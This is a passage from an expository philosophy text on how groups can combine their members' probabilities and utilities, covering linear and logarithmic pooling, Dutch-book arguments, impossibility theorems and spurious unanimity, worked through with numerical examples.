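| Before the forecast | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partners update, then pool | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Partners pool, then update the pool | – | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The logarithmic pool passes because its weights add up to 1. The forecast contributes a factor of 4^(1/2), or 2, through each partner, and the two factors multiply to 4.

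With the linear pool, the order of updating and pooling matters except in special cases. According to a theorem of Albert Madansky's that Elkin and Pettigrew present for two members, the order makes no difference only if one member has all the weight, the members agree on how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or they agree on how probable the evidence is. Mara and Tom meet none of these conditions. Suppose both give a forecast of clear skies a probability of 0.8 if there will be frost and 0.2 if not. Since Mara thinks frost likely, she gave the forecast a probability of 0.68, while Tom gave it only 0.32.

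We can also use those two numbers to correct the result. Howard Raiffa proved that the two orders agree if each member's new weight is proportional to her old weight multiplied by the probability she gave to the evidence. Mara's weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.68 and Tom's should fall to 0.32. Then 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 gives the correct result, 0.80.

Elkin and Pettigrew think this makes the failure less damaging. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horses, but Daniel thought it very likely that Sugar won yesterday's race and Fang thought it very unlikely. The newspaper reports that she won. Daniel now has the better record, so it seems right to give him more weight on today's race. If so, the mistake is to keep the weights fixed after getting evidence about the forecasters as well as the horse. Dietrich and List point out that if a group does keep them fixed, whoever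 controls the information can influence the group by choosing when to release it. For example, a fuel salesman who knew about the clear skies would wait until the partners had pooled their probabilities.

A recent positive result relies on Madansky's last exception, in which members agree on how probable the evidence is. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) considers groups whose members already give the same probabilities to some set of propositions, their common ground, and who learn only about those propositions. In its example, three people all give 0.7 to the claim that an aging population is straining health care and pensions. They give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to the conjunction of this claim and a second one, that the country needs immigration policies to attract skilled workers. If they learn that the first claim is true, their probabilities for the second become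 0.86, 0.71 and 0.43, which average 0.67. Averaging their distributions first and then conditioning gives 0.467 / 0.7, which is also 0.67. The results match because everyone divides by the same number, so the division can come before or after the averaging.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that the members still agree on the common ground after each round of learning, so the group can go on to learn another proposition from it. This result helps a group whose members agree on how likely a piece of news is but disagree on what it would mean. It doesn't help Mara and Tom, who agree on what a clear sky means but disagree about frost. They therefore can't agree on how probable the forecast was, unless the forecast is unrelated to frost.

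### How a stockbroker exploits the average

In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) argue that a group that doesn't update its probabilities by conditioning can be made to lose money for certain. Their argument adapts the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

The board of Acme Corp consists of two equal blocs, both of which want only to maximize the company's expected profit. The anvil optimists give a planned anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a planned balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The balloon optimists reverse these probabilities. Both blocs think the two factories' successes are independent. The board bets according to the equal linear pool.

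A stockbroker offers the board a ticket for $20,000 that pays $37,000 if exactly one of the factories succeeds. Each bloc gives this a probability of 4/9 + 1/9, or 5/9, so the ticket is worth about $20,560 and the board buys it. A year later, the anvil factory fails. The broker now offers a second ticket for $18,000 that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory also fails. The anvil factory's failure hasn't changed either bloc's estimate for the balloon factory, so one bloc gives its failure a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. The average is 1/2, so the ticket is worth $18,500 and the board buys it too.

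The board has paid $38,000. If the balloon factory succeeds, the first ticket pays $37,000, and if it fails, the second does. If the anvil factory had succeeded instead, the broker would have sold the board a ticket on the success of the balloon factory, with the same result. The board loses $1,000 whatever happens, even if the broker explains her plan beforehand. No member betting alone would have been sure to lose.

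The probabilities for the four possible outcomes show what went wrong:

| | Both succeed | Only anvils | Only balloons | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil optimists | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Balloon optimists | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Linear pool | 2/9 | 5/18 | 5/18 | 2/9 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The board averaged its members' probabilities again. If it had instead conditioned its pooled distribution on the failure of the anvils, it would have given the failure of the balloons a probability of 2/9 divided by 1/2, or 4/9. The second ticket would then have been worth about $16,440, and the board would have refused it.

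The logarithmic pool gives a probability of 1/2 to exactly one factory succeeding, which makes the first ticket worth $18,500. The board therefore declines the ticket, and the company avoids the sure loss. But it does so only by overruling every member of the board, since they all wanted to buy the ticket.

Acme could also avoid the loss and keep the linear pool by pooling its members' probabilities once, at the start, and then conditioning the result on new evidence without consulting the members again. Russell and colleagues similarly suggest that people who want to split the difference in a disagreement should average the opinions they held before the evidence, then condition on the evidence. A board that did this would have a stable expectation of its own while its members kept theirs. After a few years, however, its probabilities could be far from any equal average of its members' current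 opinions, and the members might reasonably ask why they should keep betting by the board's probabilities.

### Correlations that nobody believes in

The table also shows a problem with linear pooling that doesn't involve learning. Every board member thinks that the two factories are independent. The linear pool gives each factory a 1/2 chance of success, so independence would require a 1/4 chance that both succeed, but the pool gives 2/9. The board as a whole therefore considers the balloon factory more likely to succeed if the anvil factory fails, although no member does.

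The correlation arises because, if the anvils fail, the anvil optimists look less reliable, and they are also the people who expected the balloons to fail. An outsider who thought one bloc was right but didn't know which would reason the same way. But the correlation is misleading as a claim about how the factories are connected.

Elkin and Pettigrew regard pooling's failure to preserve independence as serious because it too can lead to a sure loss. Bill and Sue disagree about a biased coin and about the weather, but both think the coin doesn't affect the rain. After pooling, they set prices for four bets, one on each combination of heads or tails with rain or no rain. Each bet pays $1,000 if its combination occurs. They price two of the bets using the pooled probability of the combination itself. For the other two, they multiply the pooled probabilities of the separate events, since they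 still believe the events are independent. A bookmaker buys all four bets for $947.50 and is certain to collect $1,000.

This example is weaker than the case of Acme. The pooled probabilities of the four combinations add up to 1, so Bill and Sue would lose nothing if they used them throughout. They lose money because they also insist on an independence that their pooled distribution lacks. The example shows only that a composite can't both adopt the linear pool and keep all of its members' shared judgments of independence.

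Some judgments of independence may not be worth keeping. Russell and colleagues repeat Carl Wagner's example of a six-sided die. One person thinks the die is fair, which makes landing on an even number independent of landing on a multiple of three. Another thinks the die is weighted, but in a way that happens to leave these two events independent. A compromise between the two opinions doesn't obviously need to preserve that coincidence. Dietrich and List propose to protect only independencies that reflect how causes are connected, which would include the independence of the coin and the rain but not that of the two die events.

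The logarithmic pool doesn't always preserve independence either, though it does when there are at most four possible outcomes, as with Acme's factories. Suppose the second person thinks the die is nine times as likely to land on 2 as on 4 and has a 1/6 chance of landing on each of the other faces. Both people give an even number a probability of 1/2, whether or not the number is a multiple of three. In their equally weighted logarithmic pool, the probability of an even number is still 1/2 if the number is a multiple of three, but only about 0.47 if it isn't.

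### How finely to divide the outcomes

Suppose that on another night Mara gives a hard frost 0.4, a light frost 0.1 and no frost 0.5, while Tom gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both give frost of either kind a total probability of 0.5. The geometric means for the three outcomes are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.9, so the logarithmic pool gives no frost a probability of about 0.56. If the partners had pooled their probabilities for just two outcomes, frost and no frost, the pool would have given no frost 0.5.

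The effect grows with the disagreement. If Mara's probabilities were 0.49, 0.01 and 0.5, and Tom's were 0.01, 0.49 and 0.5, the pool would give no frost a probability of 0.78, even though each of them gives it 0.5. Their disagreement about the kind of frost lowers the pooled probability of any frost.

Linear pools avoid this problem because they have a property called marginalization, which means that combining the members' distributions and then ignoring a distinction gives the same result as ignoring it before combining them. The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the members give that event. As Dietrich and List point out, whoever sets the agenda of a group with a linear pool can't change the group's probability for snow by adding a question about hail. With a logarithmic pool, the person who decides whether to distinguish hard frosts from light ones has some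 control over whether the partnership expects frost.

A group can reduce the problem by fixing its list of outcomes in advance. Acme had a good reason to choose a fine division, because the later bets depended on the disagreement within the question of whether exactly one factory would succeed. If the board had applied the logarithmic pool only to that question, it would have got 5/9 and bought the losing ticket. But there is often no natural place to stop dividing, and partners who divide frosts by the hour may get a different answer.

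### What no rule can combine

These problems are not peculiar to the two kinds of average. Russell and colleagues look for a rule that follows conditioning, in the sense that the two orders of pooling and learning agree, and that has some other attractive features:

- **Non-dictatorship.** No single member's probabilities are always the group's.
- **Anonymity.** As in List and Pettit's theorem, it makes no difference who holds which opinions.
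- **Irrelevant alternatives.** The group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.
- **Neutrality.** It makes no difference which outcome has which probabilities. If the members exchanged their probabilities for rain and snow, the group's would be exchanged too.
- **Unanimity.** If all members give an event the same probability, so does the group.

Impossibility results show that no rule for combining members' probabilities satisfies conditioning, non-dictatorship and irrelevant alternatives together. They also show that no rule satisfies conditioning, anonymity, neutrality and unanimity together, and that for a group of two this holds even without neutrality.

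A short example proves the second result. Two members give three outcomes the probabilities (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) and (4/7, 1/7, 2/7). By unanimity, the group gives the third outcome 2/7. The members' opinions about the first two are mirror images, so by anonymity and neutrality the group must treat these outcomes alike and give each 5/14. Now everyone learns that the first outcome hasn't happened. The members move to (0, 2/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3), which are mirror images again, so the group must give the remaining outcomes 1/2 each. But if the group conditions its old distribution, it gets 5/9 and 4/9.

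If the rule must treat the partners alike and follow conditioning, it will sometimes violate unanimity, which looks like the hardest requirement to give up. Mara and Tom will agree on a probability, and the rule will give the partnership a different one. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the case of the workers who all opposed giving up their pay rise. Here the partnership departs from its members' shared view because it has to stay coherent over time.

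A group's distribution can follow conditioning and still reflect little of what its members think. Russell and colleagues describe a rule that starts from a fixed distribution and conditions it on whatever all the members are certain of. The group then learns coherently, but any opinion a member holds with less than certainty has no effect. If the group's probabilities must also satisfy neutrality and never jump when the members' probabilities change slightly, only weighted logarithmic pools remain.

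### Who has learned what

In the bets against Acme, all members hear the news together, but in real groups one member often learns something the others don't. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich distinguishes six versions of the requirement that a group update by conditioning. They differ in who learns the evidence (every member, exactly one member, or any number of members) and in whether the group already assigns it a probability. For example, the partnership may have probabilities for frost but none for the radio's frost forecast. It can still use the forecast if it knows how likely that forecast would be with frost and without it.

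For each version, Dietrich works out which rules satisfy it. He adds mild requirements, such as that a group be indifferent between all outcomes if all its members are. His logarithmic pools can have weights that don't add up to 1.

| Who learns the evidence | The group has a probability for it | The group has no probability for it |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | Logarithmic, at least one positive weight | Logarithmic, weights adding up to 1 |
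| Exactly one member | Logarithmic, all weights positive | Logarithmic, every weight equal to 1 |
| Any number of members | Logarithmic, all weights positive | No rule |

The middle column is permissive because learning that an event has happened means ruling out some outcomes. If one member with a positive weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, the product is zero, however large or small that weight is.

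The weights matter when evidence, such as a forecast, makes some outcomes less likely without ruling them out. Suppose only Tom hears the forecast of clear skies, and his odds on frost rise from 1/4 to 1 while Mara's stay at 4. The partnership's odds should then rise from 1 to 4. Weights of 1 give this result, but weights of one half raise the odds only to 2. If both partners hear the forecast, however, weights of 1 count it twice and raise the partnership's odds to 16. No fixed weights give the right odds in both cases, so the last cell of the table is empty.

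Dietrich takes this to show that a group cannot ignore part of what it might learn and still respond to all of it properly. A group with probabilities for every possible forecast would belong in the middle column and avoid this problem. He explains that few groups are in that position, because a group can get probabilities only for events that all its members have considered, and voting on more than a few is impractical. All his positive results require at least one outcome that every member considers possible. If members can disagree so radically that no such outcome exists, nearly all the rules in the table no longer work, leaving at best a rule that follows one member.

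### Pooling as a way to share evidence

When members disagree only because they have different evidence, the obvious standard is that the composite should believe what someone with all their evidence would believe. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) shows that the logarithmic pool meets this standard when the members start from a common prior, each learns that some event has happened, and each announces her entire new distribution.

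We can check this with the stranger in Aaronson's example. The person who learned the stranger's sex gives 1/2 to each of the two women, and the person who learned the stranger's age gives 1/2 to each of the two old people. Only the old woman gets a positive probability from both, so the logarithmic pool gives her a probability of 1. This is correct because together they know that the stranger is female and old. The equal linear pool gives the old woman 1/2, the young woman 1/4 and the old man 1/4, so it still gives positive probability to two possibilities that one member or the other has ruled out.

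The veto is usually considered a drawback of the logarithmic pool, but here it lets the pool meet the standard by giving zero probability to every outcome that any member has ruled out. Among the outcomes that remain, every member's probabilities are still proportional to the common prior, and since the weights add up to 1, the pool's are too. Any positive weights give the same result. Baccelli and Stewart also prove that linear pools with positive weights meet the standard only in the trivial case where all members have learned the same thing.

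They admit that the conditions are restrictive. Announcing a whole distribution is much more work than announcing one probability, and Elkin and Pettigrew object that it would be easier to ask the members what they had learned. The result also depends on evidence that excludes outcomes completely. Elkin and Pettigrew consider Taj, who sees 20 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and Ursula, who sees 80 heads in 200 other tosses. If they pool their opinions about the coin's bias logarithmically with equal weights, the pooled opinion is the same as if they had pooled their priors and then seen 50 heads in 150 tosses, which is half the evidence they actually saw.

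Multiplying the distributions with weights of 1 restores the full 100 heads in 300 tosses, but if Taj and Ursula share a prior, it counts that prior twice. Dietrich and List therefore recommend the logarithmic pool with weights adding up to 1 for people who have the same information but interpret it differently, and multiplication for people who have separate information. They also allow an extra factor in the product, which can cancel the repeated prior.

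The choice of pooling method makes a large difference when members agree. Elkin and Pettigrew retell a case in which a doctor is 97 percent confident of the right dose of a drug and then learns that an equally good colleague is 96 percent confident of the same dose. It seems her confidence should rise. A linear pool cannot go above 97 percent. Neither can a logarithmic pool whose weights add up to 1, if the only two possibilities are that the dose is right or wrong. Multiplicative pooling gives more than 99.8 percent, which is reasonable if the doctors relied on independent tests but far too high if they read the same chart.

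Mara and Tom probably lack a common prior, so the argument for combining evidence by logarithmic pooling only partly applies to them.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Some groups want their collective probability to report what their members think rather than what they know between them. In *On the accuracy of group credences*, Pettigrew (2016) illustrates the difference with two historians, Jonathan and Josie, who work in different archives. A controversial theory would be beyond doubt if each archive contained a particular document. Each historian has found the document in their own archive but thinks it very unlikely that the other has found theirs. The group's probability for the theory should therefore be low if it summarizes their opinions, but high if it summarizes what they know between them.

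For summaries of opinion, Pettigrew defends the linear pool on grounds of accuracy. On one common measure, the inaccuracy of a probability is the square of its distance from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three climate scientists assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 to a proposition about rising seas. If someone reported the group's probability as 0.1, each scientist would expect 0.2 to be more accurate, since it is closer to her own opinion. Pettigrew proves more generally that there is another distribution that every member expects to be more accurate exactly when the group's distribution is not a weighted average of the members'. The Acme board's logarithmic pool fails this standard, because it assigns 1/2 to an event that every member puts at 5/9.

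An average can also help an outsider who knows nothing about the subject. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three visitors to a fair guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it weighs 91. The squared error of their average is about 22, while the average of their squared errors is about 31. Unless all the guesses are the same, the equally weighted average always has a lower squared error than the expected squared error of a guess picked at random. It can still be further off than individual guesses, as it is here for two of the three.

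Elkin and Pettigrew also show that each pool stays as close as possible to the members' distributions, but under a different measure of distance. If we measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the squared differences between their probabilities, the equal linear pool has the smallest total distance from the members. If we use the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios of probabilities, the equal logarithmic pool does. So wanting to stay as close as possible to the members doesn't settle which rule to use.

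They conclude that no pooling rule suits every occasion. A linear pool works well for a summary that all members should be able to endorse. For a court that wants to know what a company's board believed when it sold a dangerous product, they recommend a rule that gives the same result whether the members' probabilities are pooled before or after learning new evidence. Otherwise, the board's liability could depend on which step the court did first. They favor multiplying the probabilities when the goal is to combine members' separate evidence.

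The same members can therefore have several collective probabilities, each suited to a different use. If Mara and Tom want a figure for tonight that neither can call unfair, the linear pool will do. If they expect to run the orchard together for years and bet on the weather every spring, they have a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool, or to pool once and then let the partnership update its own probability on new evidence. In either case, the partnership may sometimes refuse a bet that both of them would like to take, or keep a probability that neither would now choose.

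## One expected utility for members who differ in beliefs and values

So far, Mara and Tom have disagreed about frost but wanted the same thing. Members of most groups also want different things, so a composite needs a way to combine utilities as well as probabilities. The usual requirement is the Pareto condition, under which the composite must prefer one option to another whenever every member does. When members differ in both beliefs and values, this condition rules out almost every compromise between them.

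### When members agree on the probabilities

Combining preferences is hard even when they are only rankings. Suppose one member ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a majority vote gives the group no coherent ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for forming a coherent group ranking satisfies all four conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. The rule must work for any coherent individual rankings, it must respect unanimous preferences, no member's strict preferences may always prevail, and the group's comparison of two options must depend only on how the members compare those two.

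Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a more encouraging result by considering one group with fixed preferences, whose members also compare gambles. Because the preferences are fixed, he needed no condition about what the group would prefer if its members changed their minds. The members' choices between gambles show how much they like each prize. Suppose a member is indifferent between the middle one of three prizes and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best prize and a 0.6 chance of the worst. If her utility is 0 for the worst prize and 1 for the best, it is 0.4 for the middle one.

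Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each gamble, and that the members and the composite all maximize expected utility. If the composite is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = a₁U₁(x) + a₂U₂(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x) + b.

Because of the indifference condition, the composite's expected utility for a gamble can depend only on the members' expected utilities for it. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between her expected utilities for the two gambles, and the composite's is halfway between its own. With a biased coin, each is an average weighted by the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, preserves these averages.

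Suppose Mara and Tom agree that frost has a probability of 0.3, and that they can protect the crop only with a noisy wind machine. Both give a quiet night a utility of 1 if the crop survives and 0 if it is lost. A noisy night with the crop intact has a utility of 0.9 for Mara but only 0.4 for Tom, who sleeps badly. Leaving the machine off has an expected utility of 0.7 for both of them, so Mara wants to run it and Tom doesn't. With equal weights, running it has an expected utility of 0.65 for the partnership, which therefore leaves it off. If Mara had more than 60 percent of the weight, the partnership would run it.

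The indifference condition alone allows weights that are zero or even negative. If the composite must also prefer one option to another whenever some members do and the rest are indifferent, we can take all the weights to be positive. The theorem doesn't determine how large they should be, and "equal weights" means nothing until someone has chosen a scale for each person's utility. Harsanyi thought he had found an economic argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. The economist John Weymark has questioned this, because a person's attitudes to gambles may not measure her well-being.

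The partnership now has a utility function that neither partner has. Its expectation of frost, however, is just the one they already shared.

### Dick and Jane

If members differ only in their probabilities, a linear pool satisfies the Pareto condition. In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989), Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed what happens when members' utilities differ too. In their example, Dick and Jane rank three prizes in the same order and give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. They disagree about the utility of the middle prize and the probability of an event.

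| | Probability of the event | Utility of the middle prize |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A compromise between Dick and Jane would be an agent with its own probability P for the event and its own utility U for the middle prize, who prefers whatever they both prefer.

Some of their shared preferences set limits on P and U. Both would rather win the best prize if the event happens than have any chance below 0.1 of winning it in a lottery, and both would rather have any chance above 0.3 than bet on the event. The compromise must keep these preferences, so P lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Comparing the middle prize with chances of the best prize similarly shows that U lies between 0.1 and 0.4. If we plot P against U, the compromise lies in a box with Dick and Jane at opposite corners.

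This still leaves plenty of room, but other shared preferences remove nearly all of it. Consider two gambles, each of which gives the worst prize whenever it doesn't give one of the prizes listed here:

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble F | 0.8 chance of the middle prize | 0.035 chance of the best prize |
| Gamble G | 0.215 chance of the best prize | 0.2 chance of the middle prize |

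Dick expects a utility of 0.0395 from either gamble, and Jane expects 0.1205 from either. Both are therefore indifferent. Now improve F slightly by replacing a small chance ε of the worst prize with the same chance of the best prize, whether or not the event happens. Dick and Jane both prefer the improved F to G, so the compromise must too. For an agent with probability P and utility U, the improved F is better than G by

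P(0.8U − 0.215) + (1 − P)(0.035 − 0.2U) + ε = (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) − 0.015 + ε.

This has to be positive, so (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) must exceed 0.015 − ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the product must be at least 0.015. But inside the box, P is never more than 0.1 away from 0.2, and U is never more than 0.15 away from 0.25. The product can reach 0.015 only if both are as far away as possible in the same direction, which happens at P = 0.1 with U = 0.1 and at P = 0.3 with U = 0.4. These two points are Dick's and Jane's own positions, so no other compromise is possible.

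The most obvious candidate, with P = 0.2 and U = 0.25, fails because it gives F an expected utility of 0.068 and G 0.083. G would still rank higher if we improved F by 0.01. Combining Dick's beliefs with Jane's values also fails, since the product is −0.015 with P = 0.1 and U = 0.4.

So far we have used only the weak Pareto condition, which applies when *every* member strictly prefers one option. The strong condition also requires the composite to strictly prefer an option if at least one member does and nobody prefers the alternative. No compromise satisfies this condition, because it rules out the two remaining candidates, copying Dick and copying Jane. Dick is indifferent between the middle prize and a 0.1 chance of the best one, but Jane strictly prefers the middle prize, so a composite that copied Dick would violate the condition by being indifferent. A composite that copied Jane would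 also violate it, since she is indifferent between the middle prize and a 0.4 chance of the best one, while Dick strictly prefers the gamble.

The argument extends beyond these numbers to any two people who maximize expected utility, differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and share at least one strict preference between prizes. It also requires that the composite maximize expected utility and that, for all three, the utility of a prize not depend on which event happens.

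### How far the problem extends

Other results show how general the difficulty is. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider a group that forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs and, by a separate procedure, its values from their values. They require the procedure for beliefs to respect unanimous beliefs and the group's decisions to satisfy the Pareto condition. Only dictatorial procedures for beliefs meet both requirements. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish don't assume separate procedures, and show that no method gives Dick and Jane a compromise.

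In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Mongin studied groups of any size in the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, where all probabilities are personal and every event can be divided into less probable ones. He found that the weak Pareto condition leads to some form of dictatorship, in which the composite takes its probabilities or its utilities from one member. With the strong condition, no composite is possible. Both results need technical assumptions, mainly that the members' probabilities, or their utilities, are independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. Without independence, as Mongin had noted in a 1993 draft, real compromises may exist.

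A simple case of such a compromise arises if two people join Dick and Jane, one with Dick's beliefs and Jane's values and the other with Jane's beliefs and Dick's values. If the composite averages the four members' probabilities and utilities, it again gets P = 0.2 and U = 0.25. Multiplying out the two averages shows that the composite's expected utility for any option is exactly the average of the members' expected utilities, so it satisfies even the strong Pareto condition. It still prefers G to the slightly improved F, but so do the two new members, so it no longer overrules a unanimous preference. Dick and Jane alone have no compromise because each set of beliefs comes with only one set of values.

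One might hope that members with less definite opinions would be easier to combine. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) considers agents who regard some probability distributions as more plausible than others. Each distribution p carries a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. Such an agent weakly prefers f to g only if, for every distribution p,

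expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p.

A distribution with a large penalty therefore has little power to block a preference. These agents may be unable to compare some options, and their preferences may not even be transitive, so Nakamura requires much less of a composite than maximizing expected utility.

The problem remains in Nakamura's result, which assumes that for each member there is some pair of outcomes that matters to that member alone. The Pareto condition then makes the composite's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But unless some distribution is most plausible for all the members, at least one of them gets a weight of zero. If Dick thought a probability of 0.200 most plausible and Jane thought 0.201 most plausible, the composite would have to ignore one of them, even if each found the other's figure almost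 as plausible as their own. Eric Danan and colleagues had earlier reached a similar result for agents who treat each distribution as either plausible or not. In that result, the composite can give weight to every member if they all have at least one plausible distribution in common.

### Averaging expected utilities

A composite can always satisfy the Pareto condition by averaging its members' expected utilities directly. If Dick and Jane have equal weight, the composite assigns F and G an expected utility of 0.08 each, and it prefers F if F is improved at all. But this composite doesn't calculate expected utility in the ordinary way, from one probability distribution and one utility function.

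Look at how it treats the middle prize. Jane gives the event a probability three times as high as Dick does, so in the part of the calculation where the event happens, her values count three times as much as his. There the middle prize is worth

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.325.

If the event doesn't happen, the same calculation with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 gives about 0.23. The composite's taste for the middle prize depends on whether the event happens, although neither member's taste does. It acts as if it liked the prize more when Jane is right. This becomes important when a composite makes a series of decisions.

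We also have less reason to say that such a composite has an expectation. We could halve the probability of the event, double the composite's utilities for everything that happens with it, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, adjusting the utilities to match. The composite would make all the same choices. Its behavior would still count as coherent, but we could no longer infer from it what the composite expects. Seidenfeld and his colleagues went on to consider utilities that depend on events but can still be separated from probabilities. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), they found that even then, two people have a compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

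### When people agree for opposite reasons

The other option is to weaken the Pareto condition. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue that the condition was never convincing. They describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, though either can still back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Even at 85 percent, each man's expected utility from fighting is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5, or 0.1, so both prefer the duel.

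A gentleman with these utilities should fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6. If the two agreed on the probabilities, their chances couldn't both be that high, so at least one would back down. They agree to the duel only because their opposing beliefs about who will win offset their opposing preferences about who wins. Gilboa and colleagues deny that this agreement gives society a reason to favor the duel, but they don't conclude that society must forbid it.

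They take the term for such agreement from Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 and published much later. Unanimity is spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. Some expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that it will end a way of life they dislike. Others treasure that way of life and expect only a little more traffic. Mongin thinks that an international organization offering to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build it. Voters can also agree spuriously on a decision rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all favor requiring a two-thirds majority, because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with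 it.

Dick and Jane's shared preference for the improved F is also spurious. Dick cares little for the middle prize and expects the event not to happen, so he likes F for the chance of the best prize it offers in that case. Jane likes F for its large chance of the middle prize if the event does happen. If the improvement is small, each thinks F is worse than G in the case that leads the other to prefer F. This makes the original impossibility less alarming, since its proof requires a composite to respect this kind of agreement.

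Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto condition to options for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the composite must be too. They prove that a composite that maximizes expected utility satisfies this condition if and only if its utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities.

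The part about utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because members face these options with shared probabilities. It's more surprising that a condition about shared probabilities determines what the composite should do when probabilities differ. The proof starts with an event that all members consider exactly 50 percent likely. One bet pays a good prize if the event happens and a bad one if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. All members are indifferent between the two bets, so the composite must be too, which means it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues assume that events are finely divisible, so they can combine pieces of different events into new ones that everyone considers 50 percent likely. They use these new events to show that the composite's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and does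 so linearly.

This permits the compromises that the full Pareto condition excluded. Dick and Jane can form a composite with P = 0.2 and U = 0.25. If society gives both duelists equal weight, it assigns a utility of (1 − 5)/2, or −2, to either man's death, so it prefers no duel regardless of who it thinks would win. Unless we add further conditions, the weights can still be zero or negative, and one member can have all the weight.

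### Agreement about probabilities can mislead too

The restricted condition relies on members' agreement about probabilities, but Mongin gives an example in which such agreement is misleading. An urn contains a few white balls and many black ones, say one white ball in every ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that together they drew an even number of white balls (none or two).

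Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and gives an even total a probability of 0.1. Someone who has drawn a black ball gives it 0.9. If both people say 0.1, an observer who knows the setup can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even. Yet any rule that adopts a probability whenever everyone agrees on it gives 0.1. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would make the same inference and raise their probabilities to 1.

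Mongin considered a Pareto condition that binds a composite only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities *and* utilities, and he took the urn as a reason to doubt even that condition. In *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), Marcus Pivato and Élise Flore Tchouante make the related objection that the restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues can require a composite to follow a unanimous preference that all its members would abandon if they properly pooled what they know.

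Members can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons without having any private evidence. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) imagines a group who all want Britain to stay in the European Union because they believe that leaving would harm its economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers predicted harm and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich calls such a shared preference indirectly spurious because the shared belief behind it depends on conflicting beliefs.

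### Combining values linearly and beliefs geometrically

Dietrich's second objection concerns how the composite that Gilboa and colleagues allow updates its beliefs. The composite maximizes expected utility at any one time, but its probabilities come from a linear pool, so they don't generally change by conditioning when members learn something. He illustrates this with his own version of the duel.

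The first gentleman gives winning a utility of 1 and losing −5. The second, who is reckless, gives winning 1 and dying 0. Both give no duel a utility of 0. There are three possible states: the first gentleman is stronger and would win, the second is stronger and would win, or the second has a better weapon and would win. The gentlemen then learn that neither has a better weapon. Two composites give equal weight to both men's values and beliefs, but one combines the beliefs with a linear pool and the other with a logarithmic (geometric) pool.

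| | Chance that the first wins, before the news | Expected utility of the duel, before | Chance that the first wins, after the news | Expected utility of the duel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool of beliefs | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Logarithmic pool of beliefs | 0.51 | −0.74 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

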